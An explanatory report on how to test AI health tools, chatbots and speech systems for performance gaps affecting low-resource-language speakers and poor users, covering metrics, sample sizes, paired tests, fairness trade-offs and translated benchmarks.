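# Testing AI systems for bias against vulnerable and linguistically marginalised people in low-income settings

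## What bias testing is, and what makes low-income settings different

Bias testing checks whether an AI system serves some people worse than others, and by how much. Health services and charities in low-income settings are trying out AI to answer medical questions, read eye photographs and enrol mothers in care programmes. Developers mostly build and test such tools in English and on data from rich countries. The people who use them often speak another language, have different illnesses and own cheaper phones, so a high score in the developer's setting may not predict how well a tool will work for them.

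Bias here means a systematic difference in how well, how safely or how respectfully a system serves one group compared with another. A tool is biased, and not just inaccurate, if its wrong answers fall mostly on speakers of one language, whether or not anyone intended it. International standards define bias similarly, as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some people, groups or objects compared with others (Smith, 2023, *Operationalising AI bias standards*).

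Vulnerable groups are people who are more exposed to harm from a wrong output, or less able to notice or contest it, for example because of poverty, illness, displacement, low literacy or minority status. ISO/IEC (2024), the joint international standards bodies, list personal, situational and market factors among the causes of vulnerability, and add that further groups at risk can emerge where groups overlap. For example, a tool may work tolerably for women, for older people and for speakers of a minority language taken separately, but badly for older women who speak that language.

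A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces answers in ordinary language. A low-resource language is one with little digital text or speech for training and testing such models, however many people speak it. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025) contrasts Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but good digital records. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

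Some tools classify people as having a condition or not having it. Testers of these tools count four outcomes: true positives (TP), people with the condition whom the tool flags; false negatives (FN), people with the condition whom it misses; true negatives (TN), people without the condition whom it clears; and false positives (FP), people without the condition whom it wrongly flags. Testers use these counts to calculate two ratios.

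Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its sensitivity was 87% in validation but between 60% and 80% in public screening in northern India, where its specificity fell as low as 14%. At the lowest of these figures, the program would miss 40 of every 100 people with the disease, compared with 13 in validation, and wrongly flag 86 of every 100 people without it.

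### One question, from speech to action

Community health workers are often the first people a village turns to when someone is ill. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* reports that in Rwanda they typically have limited clinical training and follow a fixed national decision tree. Suppose a two-year-old girl in northern Ghana has had a fever for three days and will not drink, and her malaria test was negative. A community health worker speaks into a phone in Dagbani to ask an AI system whether the girl's mother should take her to the clinic that night.

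Errors can start with the recording. A cheap microphone in a crowded clinic misses words that a good one in a quiet office picks up. *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (Pant, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes models used in India to screen for lung disease from speech and coughs. The models' scores were stable under controlled conditions, but in the field the reliability of their predictions depended on noise, microphones and the person operating the device.

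Software then turns the sound into text. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of words it swaps, drops or adds divided by the number of words spoken. Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested recognisers built for particular Ghanaian languages on adolescent health recordings and found error rates of 56% for Dagbani, 62% for Twi and 64% for Ewe, on 50 recordings each. Many such errors are harmless, but losing the word "negative" from the question about the child is not. Very short sounds cause trouble even in English. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical uses, reports that Google and Amazon systems failed on more than 90% of sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which mean yes and no in a consultation.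 It also reports higher error rates for Black speakers.

If the system works internally in English, it must next translate. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo describes automatic translations into Vietnamese that made sense word by word but were wrong for the culture. Moore and colleagues found no local equivalent for some English health terms. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* found a high rate of clinically significant errors in live clinic conversations, though the sample was small.

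Models perform worse the less a question resembles their training data, so speakers of low-resource languages can get worse answers even when their questions are transcribed correctly. Any transcription errors add to this disadvantage. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat lower scores for answers in Kinyarwanda than in English.

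A model's answer can be medically sound but wrong for the user's location. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom in which a model recommended part of a US telephone number and then, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number.

The last step is the action, where Bean and colleagues found the largest loss. Three LLMs working alone on ten written medical scenarios named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%. Part of the loss occurred because users left out symptoms or the models misread them, so a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. The rest occurred when users did not include a correct suggestion in their final answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command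 R+) are now old, and the loss may be smaller with newer ones. Still, the participants were adults in a rich country, typing at leisure about an imaginary illness. The health worker in Ghana has a sick child in front of her and may be inclined to believe whatever answer she gets. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) gave community health workers in India a WhatsApp chatbot and found that the workers trusted it and treated it as an authority.

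### Testing a model and testing a system

Testing a model means running it on prepared inputs and comparing its outputs with accepted answers or people's ratings. Testing a system also covers every other step between a person speaking into the microphone and the resulting action. Most published scores cover only the model, and they can greatly understate a group's disadvantage.

*SEA-HELM Audio* (Adila, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same LLMs on the same instructions, given as text and as speech that a recogniser had to transcribe. With text, Tamil scored 10 to 15 points below English. Switching to speech lowered English scores by 21 to 28 points and Tamil scores by 40, which widened the gap to between 22 and 34 points. A text-only benchmark would have shown less than half of Tamil's disadvantage. Speech does not always widen the gap with English, since Malay scores fell no more than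 English scores in one of the two setups. The speech was synthetic, so the artificial voice may account for some of Tamil's loss, and real callers on phones could do better or worse.

*FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) uses recorded human speech to test a telephone agent that fills in an enrolment form for Hindi-speaking mothers in rural India. With perfect transcripts, most of the eleven LLMs tested captured more than 98% of the form's fields correctly. With speech recognisers' transcripts of the recordings, the typical model lost between 7 and 14 points, depending on the recogniser, and one lost 41. The ranking also changed, and GPT-5.5, which was best at extracting single answers from clean text, was only middling at completing forms from speech. Some errors did not affect the finished form. One model kept returning numbers in the wrong format, but a simple rule later in the process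 corrected them, and its forms were perfect. All the audio came from five women reading scripted answers, so actual callers probably vary more.

Small gaps at each step deserve attention because they compound. Suppose each of the six steps, from recording to action, preserves what matters 95% of the time for one group and 85% of the time for another, and that failures are independent. The whole chain works 74% of the time for the first group (0.95 to the sixth power) and 38% for the second, so a ten-point gap at each step becomes a 36-point gap overall. Real failures are not independent, as the self-correcting forms show, which is a reason to measure the whole chain rather than multiply component scores.

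Pant and colleagues at the Indian organisation Wadhwani AI propose that developers publish separate results for the components, for the complete task, and for the performance lost under noise, weak networks or cheaper devices. They have not yet piloted the scheme. Reporting the results separately still makes sense, because developers can learn from an end-to-end score that Dagbani speakers get worse help, but they need the component scores to find where to fix it.

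### Worse than what?

Any claim that a tool works badly for a group needs a point of comparison. Testers use three: the tool's performance in English or for a majority group, the help people can get locally now, and a standard fixed in advance.

They can disagree. Suppose a health advice tool gives safe and complete answers to 90 of 100 questions in English and to 78 of the same 100 in a local language. Without it, health workers telephone a nurse at the district clinic, whose answers meet the same mark 65 times. The tool fails the comparison with English by 12 points and passes the comparison with local help by 13. If the health ministry requires 85, the tool is acceptable in English and unacceptable in the local language. (All these numbers are invented. Rutunda and colleagues found the same pattern in Rwanda, where the models' answers scored lower in Kinyarwanda than in English and still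 beat those of local clinicians.)

Only comparing the tool's performance between groups measures bias. That comparison cannot settle whether to use the tool, because a tool can be equally bad for everyone, and a developer could close the gap by making the English version worse. Comparing the tool with local help is closer to the decision a clinic faces, but the result depends heavily on what counts as local help. In Nigeria, PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) cites an earlier study in which community health workers did well when they could consult a doctor by telephone. A tool that outperforms an unaided worker may not outperform one with that support. The comparison also carries a moral risk, because the bar is lower where existing care is worse, so a faulty tool could look acceptable for the people with the poorest care. A fixed standard guards against this, provided someone can justify the threshold.

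Reporting all three seems wisest. In Bean and colleagues' study, a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge, and named relevant conditions more often than the people with LLMs did. Scores for the models alone would not have shown this.

### How an average hides a group

Mirugwe gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is right 92% of the time overall and 74% of the time in one subgroup. Both figures can be true because the overall score is a weighted average:

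overall accuracy = s × (accuracy in the subgroup) + (1 − s) × (accuracy for everyone else)

where s is the subgroup's share of the test. If that share is 10%, everyone else must be getting 94%, since 0.1 × 74 + 0.9 × 94 = 92. The tool is wrong for 26 in 100 people in the subgroup and for 6 in 100 of the others, more than four times as often. The average hardly registers any of this. Were accuracy in the subgroup to collapse from 74% to 54%, the headline would slip from 92% to 90%.

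The overall accuracy figure also depends on who was in the test. In a district where everyone belongs to the subgroup, the same tool would be 74% accurate, other things equal.

The remedy is to report a separate score for each group, with enough cases in each group to support it. Moore and colleagues tried KasaHealth, a voice app, with 50 people in Ghana, and users gave a thumbs-up to all 26 health exchanges they rated. Fourteen of those exchanges were in Dagbani, eleven in Twi and only one in Ewe. Across all the app's ratings, Ewe received one thumbs-up and sixteen thumbs-down. The number of cases needed depends on the statistical design, but one is too few. User approval is also a weak measure, because users who can't tell that an answer is wrong may well approve of it.

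### What differs in low-income settings

The problems described so far could also occur in rich countries, for example to a Tamil speaker in Singapore or a Black patient in the United States. Poverty adds conditions that tests designed in richer settings tend to leave out.

Devices and connectivity are the most visible differences. The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 2 billion people remain offline. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on the same figures, breaks them down by income. In low-income countries 32% of people use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries; 57% own a mobile phone, compared with more than 95%; and 5G reaches 4%, compared with 86%. A test on a new phone with a fast connection therefore reflects conditions that are unusual in low-income settings. Pant and colleagues would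 add dropped connections, timeouts and out-of-date local copies of the reference material to the test conditions. Records of live use, which many developers rely on to find faults, leave out people who could not connect.

Common illnesses and the options for diagnosing and treating them differ between settings. Malaria was the most common named topic among the questions Rutunda and colleagues gathered from Rwandan health workers. The first diagnosis to consider for a fever depends on whether malaria is common or almost unknown in the area. Tests and treatments may also be scarce. An answer that recommends a scan or drug the nearest clinic does not have could earn full marks in an American medical exam but leave the health worker without a plan they can carry out.

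Low literacy prevents users from checking an app's transcript of what they said, a safeguard that designers take for granted. Dalmia and colleagues cite India's national family health survey, in which more than half of the women in the poorest fifth of the population could not read at all. These women need to speak to an app and hear its replies, so they have the most to lose from transcription errors and are the least able to catch them.

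Low-income settings also differ in recourse, meaning what a person can do after an error. In the programmes Dalmia and colleagues describe, administrators allocate resources from the enrolment record, so a wrongly captured answer can delay or deny care, and the mother may never learn why. Regulators offer limited protection. Mirugwe argues that AI has outpaced regulation and left lower-income settings exposed to tools validated elsewhere. Where people cannot see an error or have nobody to complain to, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a tool works. Testers therefore have to look for failures themselves, including among people who gave up halfway through the call.

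## How to measure a performance gap between groups

Before they see any scores, testers measuring a gap should decide which harm to count, which groups to compare, which metric to use, whom to sample, how to establish the correct answers and how to report the result. If they choose afterwards from enough metrics and groups, they could make almost any tool look fair or unfair.

### The harm, the groups and the metric

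*From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* points out that a missed case can delay treatment, while a false alarm can cause anxiety and needless tests. A false alarm may also cost a poor family a bus fare and a day's wages. Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, recommend focusing on sensitivity when missed cases do more damage, and on specificity and positive predictive value (PPV) when needless follow-up does. PPV is the share of flagged people who have the condition, or TP / (TP + FP). For a chatbot, the equivalent of a missed case is an answer that tells a mother to wait at home with a child who needs a clinic. Testers should count such answers separately from harmless inaccuracies.

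Testers often compare results by sex, age and ethnicity because those are in the records, but other differences can matter as much. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, reports much lower specificity among people who have had the disease before, because old scars resemble active illness. Health workers and patients probably know of groups that no database records, such as women who share a husband's phone.

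Records often do not show which group each person belongs to. Mirugwe reports that the demographic make-up of the training data was disclosed for fewer than 30% of authorised AI medical devices. A tool can still treat groups differently when group membership is not recorded. For example, image models can infer patients' self-reported race from medical scans, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. People whose group is not recorded should have their own row in the results, because they may differ from everyone else. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, women whose ethnicity was "not specified" were one of two groups in which the AI arm found fewer cancers than the human arm. The difference was 6 points, but with only 83 cases it could be due to chance.

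Recording who is a refugee, has HIV or belongs to a persecuted minority could also do more harm than the bias being tested for. To reduce the risk, testers can ask a small group of volunteers about their membership instead of asking every user, store the answers apart from names, and keep only totals. They can also use a stand-in such as district or language, but this makes the gap look smaller. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another of the same size, and the stand-in puts a fifth of each group in the wrong one. The measured scores will be 88% and 82%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

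In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 publications and found 62 fairness metrics, fewer than a third of which were designed for health care. They advise against comparing overall accuracy because it combines two kinds of error. A tool could be equally accurate in two groups while missing sick people in one and wrongly flagging healthy people in the other. They find gaps in sensitivity and in the false positive rate (1 − specificity) informative if testers report both. Both measures depend on the decision threshold, the score above which a tool's output leads to action. If a tool gives a risk score, Matos and colleagues would also check how well it ranks sick people above healthy people in each group.

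### How many people a test needs

Suppose a screening tool catches 90% of people with a disease in one group and 80% in another. Testers want an 80% chance of detecting this gap (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of announcing a gap where none exists (the significance level). Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that, for groups of equal size, reduces to:

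people with the disease in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.80)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket reflects how much the two measured sensitivities would vary by chance. Testers therefore need about 200 people with the disease in each group. If 5% of people have it, they must screen about 4,000 people per group and establish the true diagnosis of each. Smaller gaps require far larger samples. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% from one of 85% takes about 680 people with the disease in each group, which means screening nearly 14,000 per group.

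If a minority makes up 2% of a district, a simple random sample needs about 200,000 people to include 4,000 of its members. Singh and colleagues recommend sampling each group separately, which solves this problem but doesn't help when too few people belong to two or more groups at once. For example, if the district has 500,000 people and older women are 15% of the minority, only 1,500 such women live there, so no sampling plan could include 4,000.

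Recruiting patients who already have a diagnosis would cut the number of people needed from 4,000 to 200, but these patients are probably sicker than the people a screening programme would find, and their disease is probably easier to spot. They have also reached a clinic, which the worst-served people may not have.

Few audits have large enough groups. The breast-screening study covered 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, estimated that detecting a five-point gap in error rates would take roughly 8,000 patients per group. All 78 of its subgroups were smaller than that, with a median of 308 patients. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Even if all 30 had been ill, the audit would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap in sensitivity only if the gap was at least about 26 points.

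Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit. For example, if a tool rejects half of all applicants and all four applicants from one minority, chance alone would produce that outcome one time in 16. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups unresolved and publishing their raw gap, their size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Testers can then collect more data or merge similar groups, though merging may hide the group that fares worst. They can also look for other evidence, such as whether the tool relies on information that the minority usually lacks.

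### Matched pairs

Separate scores for each group (disaggregated results) usually compare different people or different questions, and those differences may explain some of the gap. The two inputs in a matched pair differ in only one feature. Testers can ask a chatbot the same question in English and in Dagbani, or give it the same patient's notes twice, changing only the surname. They can rarely do this with a tool that reads X-rays, because they can't X-ray the same person as a member of each group.

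Pairs also need fewer items. Some questions are hard in any language, and with separate sets one language may get more of them by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the arithmetic for comparing two models, which works equally well for one model in two languages:

variance of the difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

A and B are the scores for the same question in each language, and n is the number of questions. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the same questions are hard in both languages, and subtracting it makes the estimate more precise. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, pairing would not improve precision.

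McNemar's test is the usual paired test for right-or-wrong answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which used it to compare models' refusals under different cues, explains that items with the same result under both conditions give no information about the difference. The test therefore uses only the items whose result changed, and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than in the other. Suppose the invented health tool, which answered 90 of 100 questions well in English and 78 in the local language, got 76 right in both languages, 14 only in English, 2 only in the local language and 8 in neither.

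test statistic = (14 − 2)² / (14 + 2) = 9

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this gap is very unlikely to be chance. With so few changed answers, an exact version of the test is safer, and it gives a probability of 0.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, testers would need to ask about 85 questions in both languages, or about 143 in each language if the questions differ.

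A hundred questions translated into ten languages still count as a hundred independent questions, not a thousand, because a question that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the others. On a mathematics benchmark of 250 problems in ten languages, Miller found that the true uncertainty was almost twice what testers would calculate by treating all 2,500 items as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of LLMs understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%.

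When the paired prompts differ in a person's identity, testers must also measure how often the model changes its answer after a simple rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they reworded a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without that comparison, the gender swap result would have looked like evidence of bias. Using the same check, they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

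Audits vary in how well they control for random variation and sensitivity to wording. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage with 9,346 paired cases, ran 500 cases twice without changes to measure random variation. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added single phrases about topics such as language, insurance or housing, and set the models to give the same output whenever they received the same prompt. That setting removes random variation but not sensitivity to wording, so comparing the effects of these phrases with those of irrelevant ones would make the results easier to interpret.

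### Correct answers that testers can trust

A measured gap is only as reliable as the answers testers treat as correct. Matos and colleagues describe a US algorithm that predicted patients' health needs from their past healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Testers who checked its predictions against costs could have found them accurate for everyone. Testers can easily make the same mistake wherever poor people use clinics less, because low use then looks like good health.

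Giving a confirmatory test only to the people a tool flags causes a different error, because it hides the cases the tool missed. Suppose a tool screens 4,000 people, of whom 200 are ill, and flags 160 of the ill and 380 healthy people. If the clinic tests only those flagged, it finds 160 cases and no misses, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 80%. Chen and colleagues recommend testing everyone, or a random sample of the people the tool cleared. In this example, testing a random tenth of the 3,460 cleared people would find about 4 of the 40 missed cases, and multiplying by ten gives an estimate of the total. The estimate is rough, because the sample could easily contain 1 or 8 missed cases instead of 4, which would put the estimated sensitivity at 94% or 67%.

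Confirmatory tests can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people who lived with tuberculosis patients, in which a routine single sputum test found only 7 of 23 existing cases. Cases that both the tool and the confirmatory test miss are not counted, so the tool looks best in groups whose disease is hard to confirm.

### Reporting the gap

With 200 ill people in each group, a measured gap of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points. With 30 in each group, the interval is −8 to 28 points, so the true gap could be in the other direction. Testers should publish the interval and the group sizes along with the gap.

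Evaluators who find a performance gap should ask what explains it. Suppose a tool catches 95% of advanced cases and 70% of early ones in both groups. If 80% of the ill people in group A have advanced disease and only 40% in group B, the tool's sensitivity is 90% in A and 80% in B. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, propose reweighting results so that the groups have the same mix of cases, which would remove this gap. They warn that reweighting cannot show whether the tool does worse on some cases because they are intrinsically harder or because developers trained it badly on them. Reweighted results help evaluators locate the problem, but unweighted results are more useful for deciding whether to use the tool, because it still misses 20% of the ill people in B and only 10% in A.

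Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. The Holm correction, one of two that the software library *evalci* (2026) offers, reduces this risk by requiring the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It should cover every comparison that testers ran, including those they would prefer not to publish. Corrections also make real gaps harder to detect, so testers have a reason to name a few main comparisons in advance.

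A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a tool performs equally well for both groups. With 30 ill people per group, a significance test would usually miss a ten-point gap, so the smallest audits would be the most likely to give false reassurance. To support a claim of equal performance, Watson and colleagues recommend equivalence testing. Testers decide in advance how large a gap they would tolerate, and conclude that performance is equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap falls within that margin.

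How large a gap to tolerate, known as the margin, is an ethical and clinical choice. Watson and colleagues illustrate their method with a rule of thumb from US employment guidance, which allows one group's rate to be as low as four-fifths of another's. They note that this would let a tool find 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in the other, which most clinicians would reject. Showing equivalence within even this loose margin takes about 3,100 people in total when 10% have the condition and a quarter belong to the disadvantaged group, and about 30,700 when 1% have it. If the margin is a ratio, the number of people needed also depends on whether testers compare the share of cases caught or the share missed, although the data are the same. In one of their examples, the first comparison takes about 1,200 people and the second 11,000. A margin in percentage points avoids this problem.

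Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, show how to report a test that finds no significant gap. They gave 24 configurations of LLMs identical pain cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, either stated or suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For pain ratings, they could claim equivalence because every difference was within one point on a ten-point scale. For opioid prescriptions, their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so they reported no detected difference, "not proof of none". The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model, the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

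### When fairness criteria conflict

A well-measured gap still leaves open what ought to be equal. Three criteria dominate the debate:

- **Equal error rates:** the tool misses the same share of ill people, and wrongly flags the same share of healthy people, in every group.
- **Equal calibration:** a given score means the same risk in every group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the condition. For a tool that only answers yes or no, a flag must mean the same thing, which requires equal PPV.
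- **Equal selection:** the tool flags the same share of every group.

They conflict when a condition is more common in one group. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 20% are ill in one district and 5% in the other.

| | People flagged | Ill people caught | Healthy people flagged | Flagged people who are ill (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A (20% ill) | 260 | 90% | 10% | 69% |
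| District B (5% ill), equal error rates | 140 | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| District B, equal PPV | 65 | 90% | 2% | 69% |
| District B, equal selection | 260 | 100% at most | 22% at least | 19% at most |

If the system has the same error rates in both districts, two out of three flags in district B are wrong. If flags are to be equally likely to be correct in both districts, the system has to wrongly flag 2% of healthy people in B and 10% in A. If it flags the same number of people in each district, at least 210 healthy people in B are sent for further tests.

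Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this, where p is the share of people who have the condition:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If the prevalence of an outcome (p) differs between groups and the positive predictive value (PPV) does not, the false positive rate or the sensitivity must differ. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists had called it biased because its error rates differed by race, and its makers replied that its PPV did not. Both were right, because 51% of Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. Even a smaller difference in prevalence can matter. In a cancer example from Watson and colleagues, recurrence rates of 13.1% and 9.5% would be enough to make PPV 36% higher in the group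 with the higher rate, even if error rates were identical.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. Let y be the average score of ill people and x that of healthy people, and suppose both are the same in every group. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its share of ill people, p:

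p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The left side of the second equation is the same for every group, so p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every ill person scores 1 and every healthy person scores 0, so a more accurate but imperfect algorithm cannot resolve the conflict.

One response to the conflict between fairness criteria is to apply different criteria to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a tool can sometimes give calibrated scores along with recommendations that have equal error rates, and demonstrates this for COMPAS. But by Chouldechova's equation, the recommendations must still have unequal positive predictive value if base rates differ between groups. A clinic that sees only the recommendations therefore still has to choose between equal error rates and equal predictive value.

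Others argue that only calibration could plausibly be a requirement of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines an algorithm that predicts each person's coin toss from the known bias of that person's coin. Nothing about it seems unfair, yet it can violate the other criteria. A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that the example leaves out how most machine learning works, which is by making predictions about a person from data on other people. Checking calibration one group at a time can also miss errors where groups overlap, since a score can be calibrated for women and for Ewe speakers but not for Ewe-speaking women.

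Matos and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum acceptable performance for every group, and Chen and colleagues take a similar view of tuberculosis screening. This seems the best starting point for health tools in low-income settings. It doesn't require every measure to be equal, which is impossible, and nobody can meet it by making the tool worse for the better-served group. A clinic could require the tool to catch at least 85% of cases in every group, and then check whether it can handle the false alarms. Testing should continue after the tool meets the minimum, since Matos and colleagues warn that groups which benefit less at first may also be the first to lose out as a tool's performance declines. Equal selection makes most sense where the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy, as with the healthcare costs, and where testers have good reason to think that the groups' true needs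 are similar.

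## Testing text and speech in low-resource languages

A parallel test extends the matched pair to a whole benchmark by asking a system the same questions in two or more languages. Testers usually translate an existing English benchmark, which is quick and gives them an English score for comparison. But the translation can introduce errors, and the questions will still be about the place where they were written.

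### What translation does to a test

If a translator loses the "not" from "the child is not drinking", the correct answer may change, and a model that answers the translated question correctly may be marked wrong. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark with 1,000 items in each of nine languages, shows how much translation errors can affect scores. Software translated the items from English, two medical experts fluent in both languages checked and corrected each one, and the team kept both versions. Across 14 LLMs, the corrections changed accuracy by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, with some scores rising and others falling.

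The experts rated the uncorrected translations highly, giving them more than 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness. But the five proprietary models in the study scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the low-resource languages than in the others, so translation alone could move a score by about as much as the gap testers were trying to measure. Upward and downward shifts partly cancel out in an average, so the overall gap is more reliable than the result for one language on one set of questions. Still, a developer who finds a four-point gap with machine-translated questions cannot tell whether the translation caused it.

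Uncorrected translations can also inflate a model's scores. When models wrote free answers and another LLM marked them, scores were lower on the corrected questions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. The HealMed team suspects that the marking model favoured the literal wording of machine translation, which differs from how real users write.

Sometimes a test sentence is translated correctly but the answer key no longer fits it. Jannah, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Disparities in Large Language Model–Based Symptom Detection for Global Disease Surveillance*, tested whether GPT-5 could spot eight symptoms and illnesses in 640 invented social media posts, which people had translated from Japanese into 11 other languages. The key lists one post as describing a cold, but the Indonesian version uses the word *pilek*, which can mean a cold or a runny nose.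 GPT-5 chose runny nose and was marked wrong, although an Indonesian might read the post the same way.

The study also shows how content stays foreign. One of the eight conditions was hay fever, which is a familiar complaint in Japan but which researchers have seldom reported in Southeast Asia. Jannah and colleagues scored the model with F1, which combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1:

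F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

Across all eight conditions, GPT-5 averaged 0.790 in six of the languages and 0.728 in the other six, all Southeast Asian. For hay fever alone, the averages were 0.865 and 0.607. Excluding hay fever would shrink the overall gap from 0.062 to about 0.034, so nearly half of the measured disadvantage came from a condition that clinicians in Laos have little reason to ask about. The test did not include dengue, which they do need to recognise.

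The remaining gap could do harm. GPT-5 found 75% of the symptoms in English posts and 66% of those in Lao posts, averaged over the eight conditions. If health officials used it to watch for outbreaks, the same amount of illness would produce about 13% fewer correct detections in Lao than in English, and officials might conclude that fewer people were ill.

A parallel test also needs the same marking in every language. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports scores for two models on 30 health questions in six languages. GPT-5.5 marked the English answers, and human experts marked all the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 in Swahili and 0.44 in English, but this gap may reflect more generous marking by the experts rather than better advice for Swahili speakers.

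Reading a model's wrong answers helps testers find faulty questions. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 114 Swiss exam questions that professional medical translators had put into German, French and Italian. Two doctors and a medical student read two models' explanations for their wrong answers and judged three of the questions too imprecise. Few benchmarks in low-resource languages have been professionally translated, so they probably have a higher share of faulty questions.

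### Questions written locally

The alternative is to write questions where people will use the tool. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024), in *AfriMed-QA*, collected 15,275 medical questions from 621 contributors in 16 countries, most of them African. The clinicians among them had to use African sources and avoid preparation material for US exams. To gather questions a patient might ask, the team showed contributors a situation, such as a roommate with stomach pain, and asked what they would want their local doctor to tell them.

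GPT-4o scored 8.86 points lower on the multiple-choice questions written by experts than on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.57 points lower. All the questions were in English, so translation does not explain the gap. Olatunji and colleagues point to differences in disease patterns, in the drugs and equipment available, and in how patients behave. For example, people with cancer often reach a doctor later than in Western countries, which changes what the doctor should do at the first visit.

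These results are from 2024, and current models may have closed much of the gap. Gemma-2B, a small model, dropped by 15.5 points, but this is little evidence about African medicine because its accuracy of 17% was below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

Even for the better models, the drop does not reliably measure bias, because the two sets contain different questions. The African questions may be harder. They were also new, whereas the US questions had been public for years and may have been in the models' training data. A parallel test would control for difficulty, but it would keep the foreign content that a locally written test avoids. Giving both sets to the same local doctors would reduce the uncertainty. If the doctors score about equally on both and the model still scores lower on the African set, difficulty probably doesn't explain the model's drop.

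A question can name a local place without testing local knowledge. In *AfriMed-QA*, models did better on questions that named African cities or countries than on the experts' questions. Trainees had written most of the questions with place names, and these may have been textbook cases with a local detail added, such as a Ugandan traveller.

The team also asked people without medical training to rate answers to the patients' questions, without telling them whether a clinician or an LLM had written each one. The raters tended to prefer the LLMs' answers, but they were judging relevance, helpfulness and local fit. The team deliberately did not ask them about correctness.

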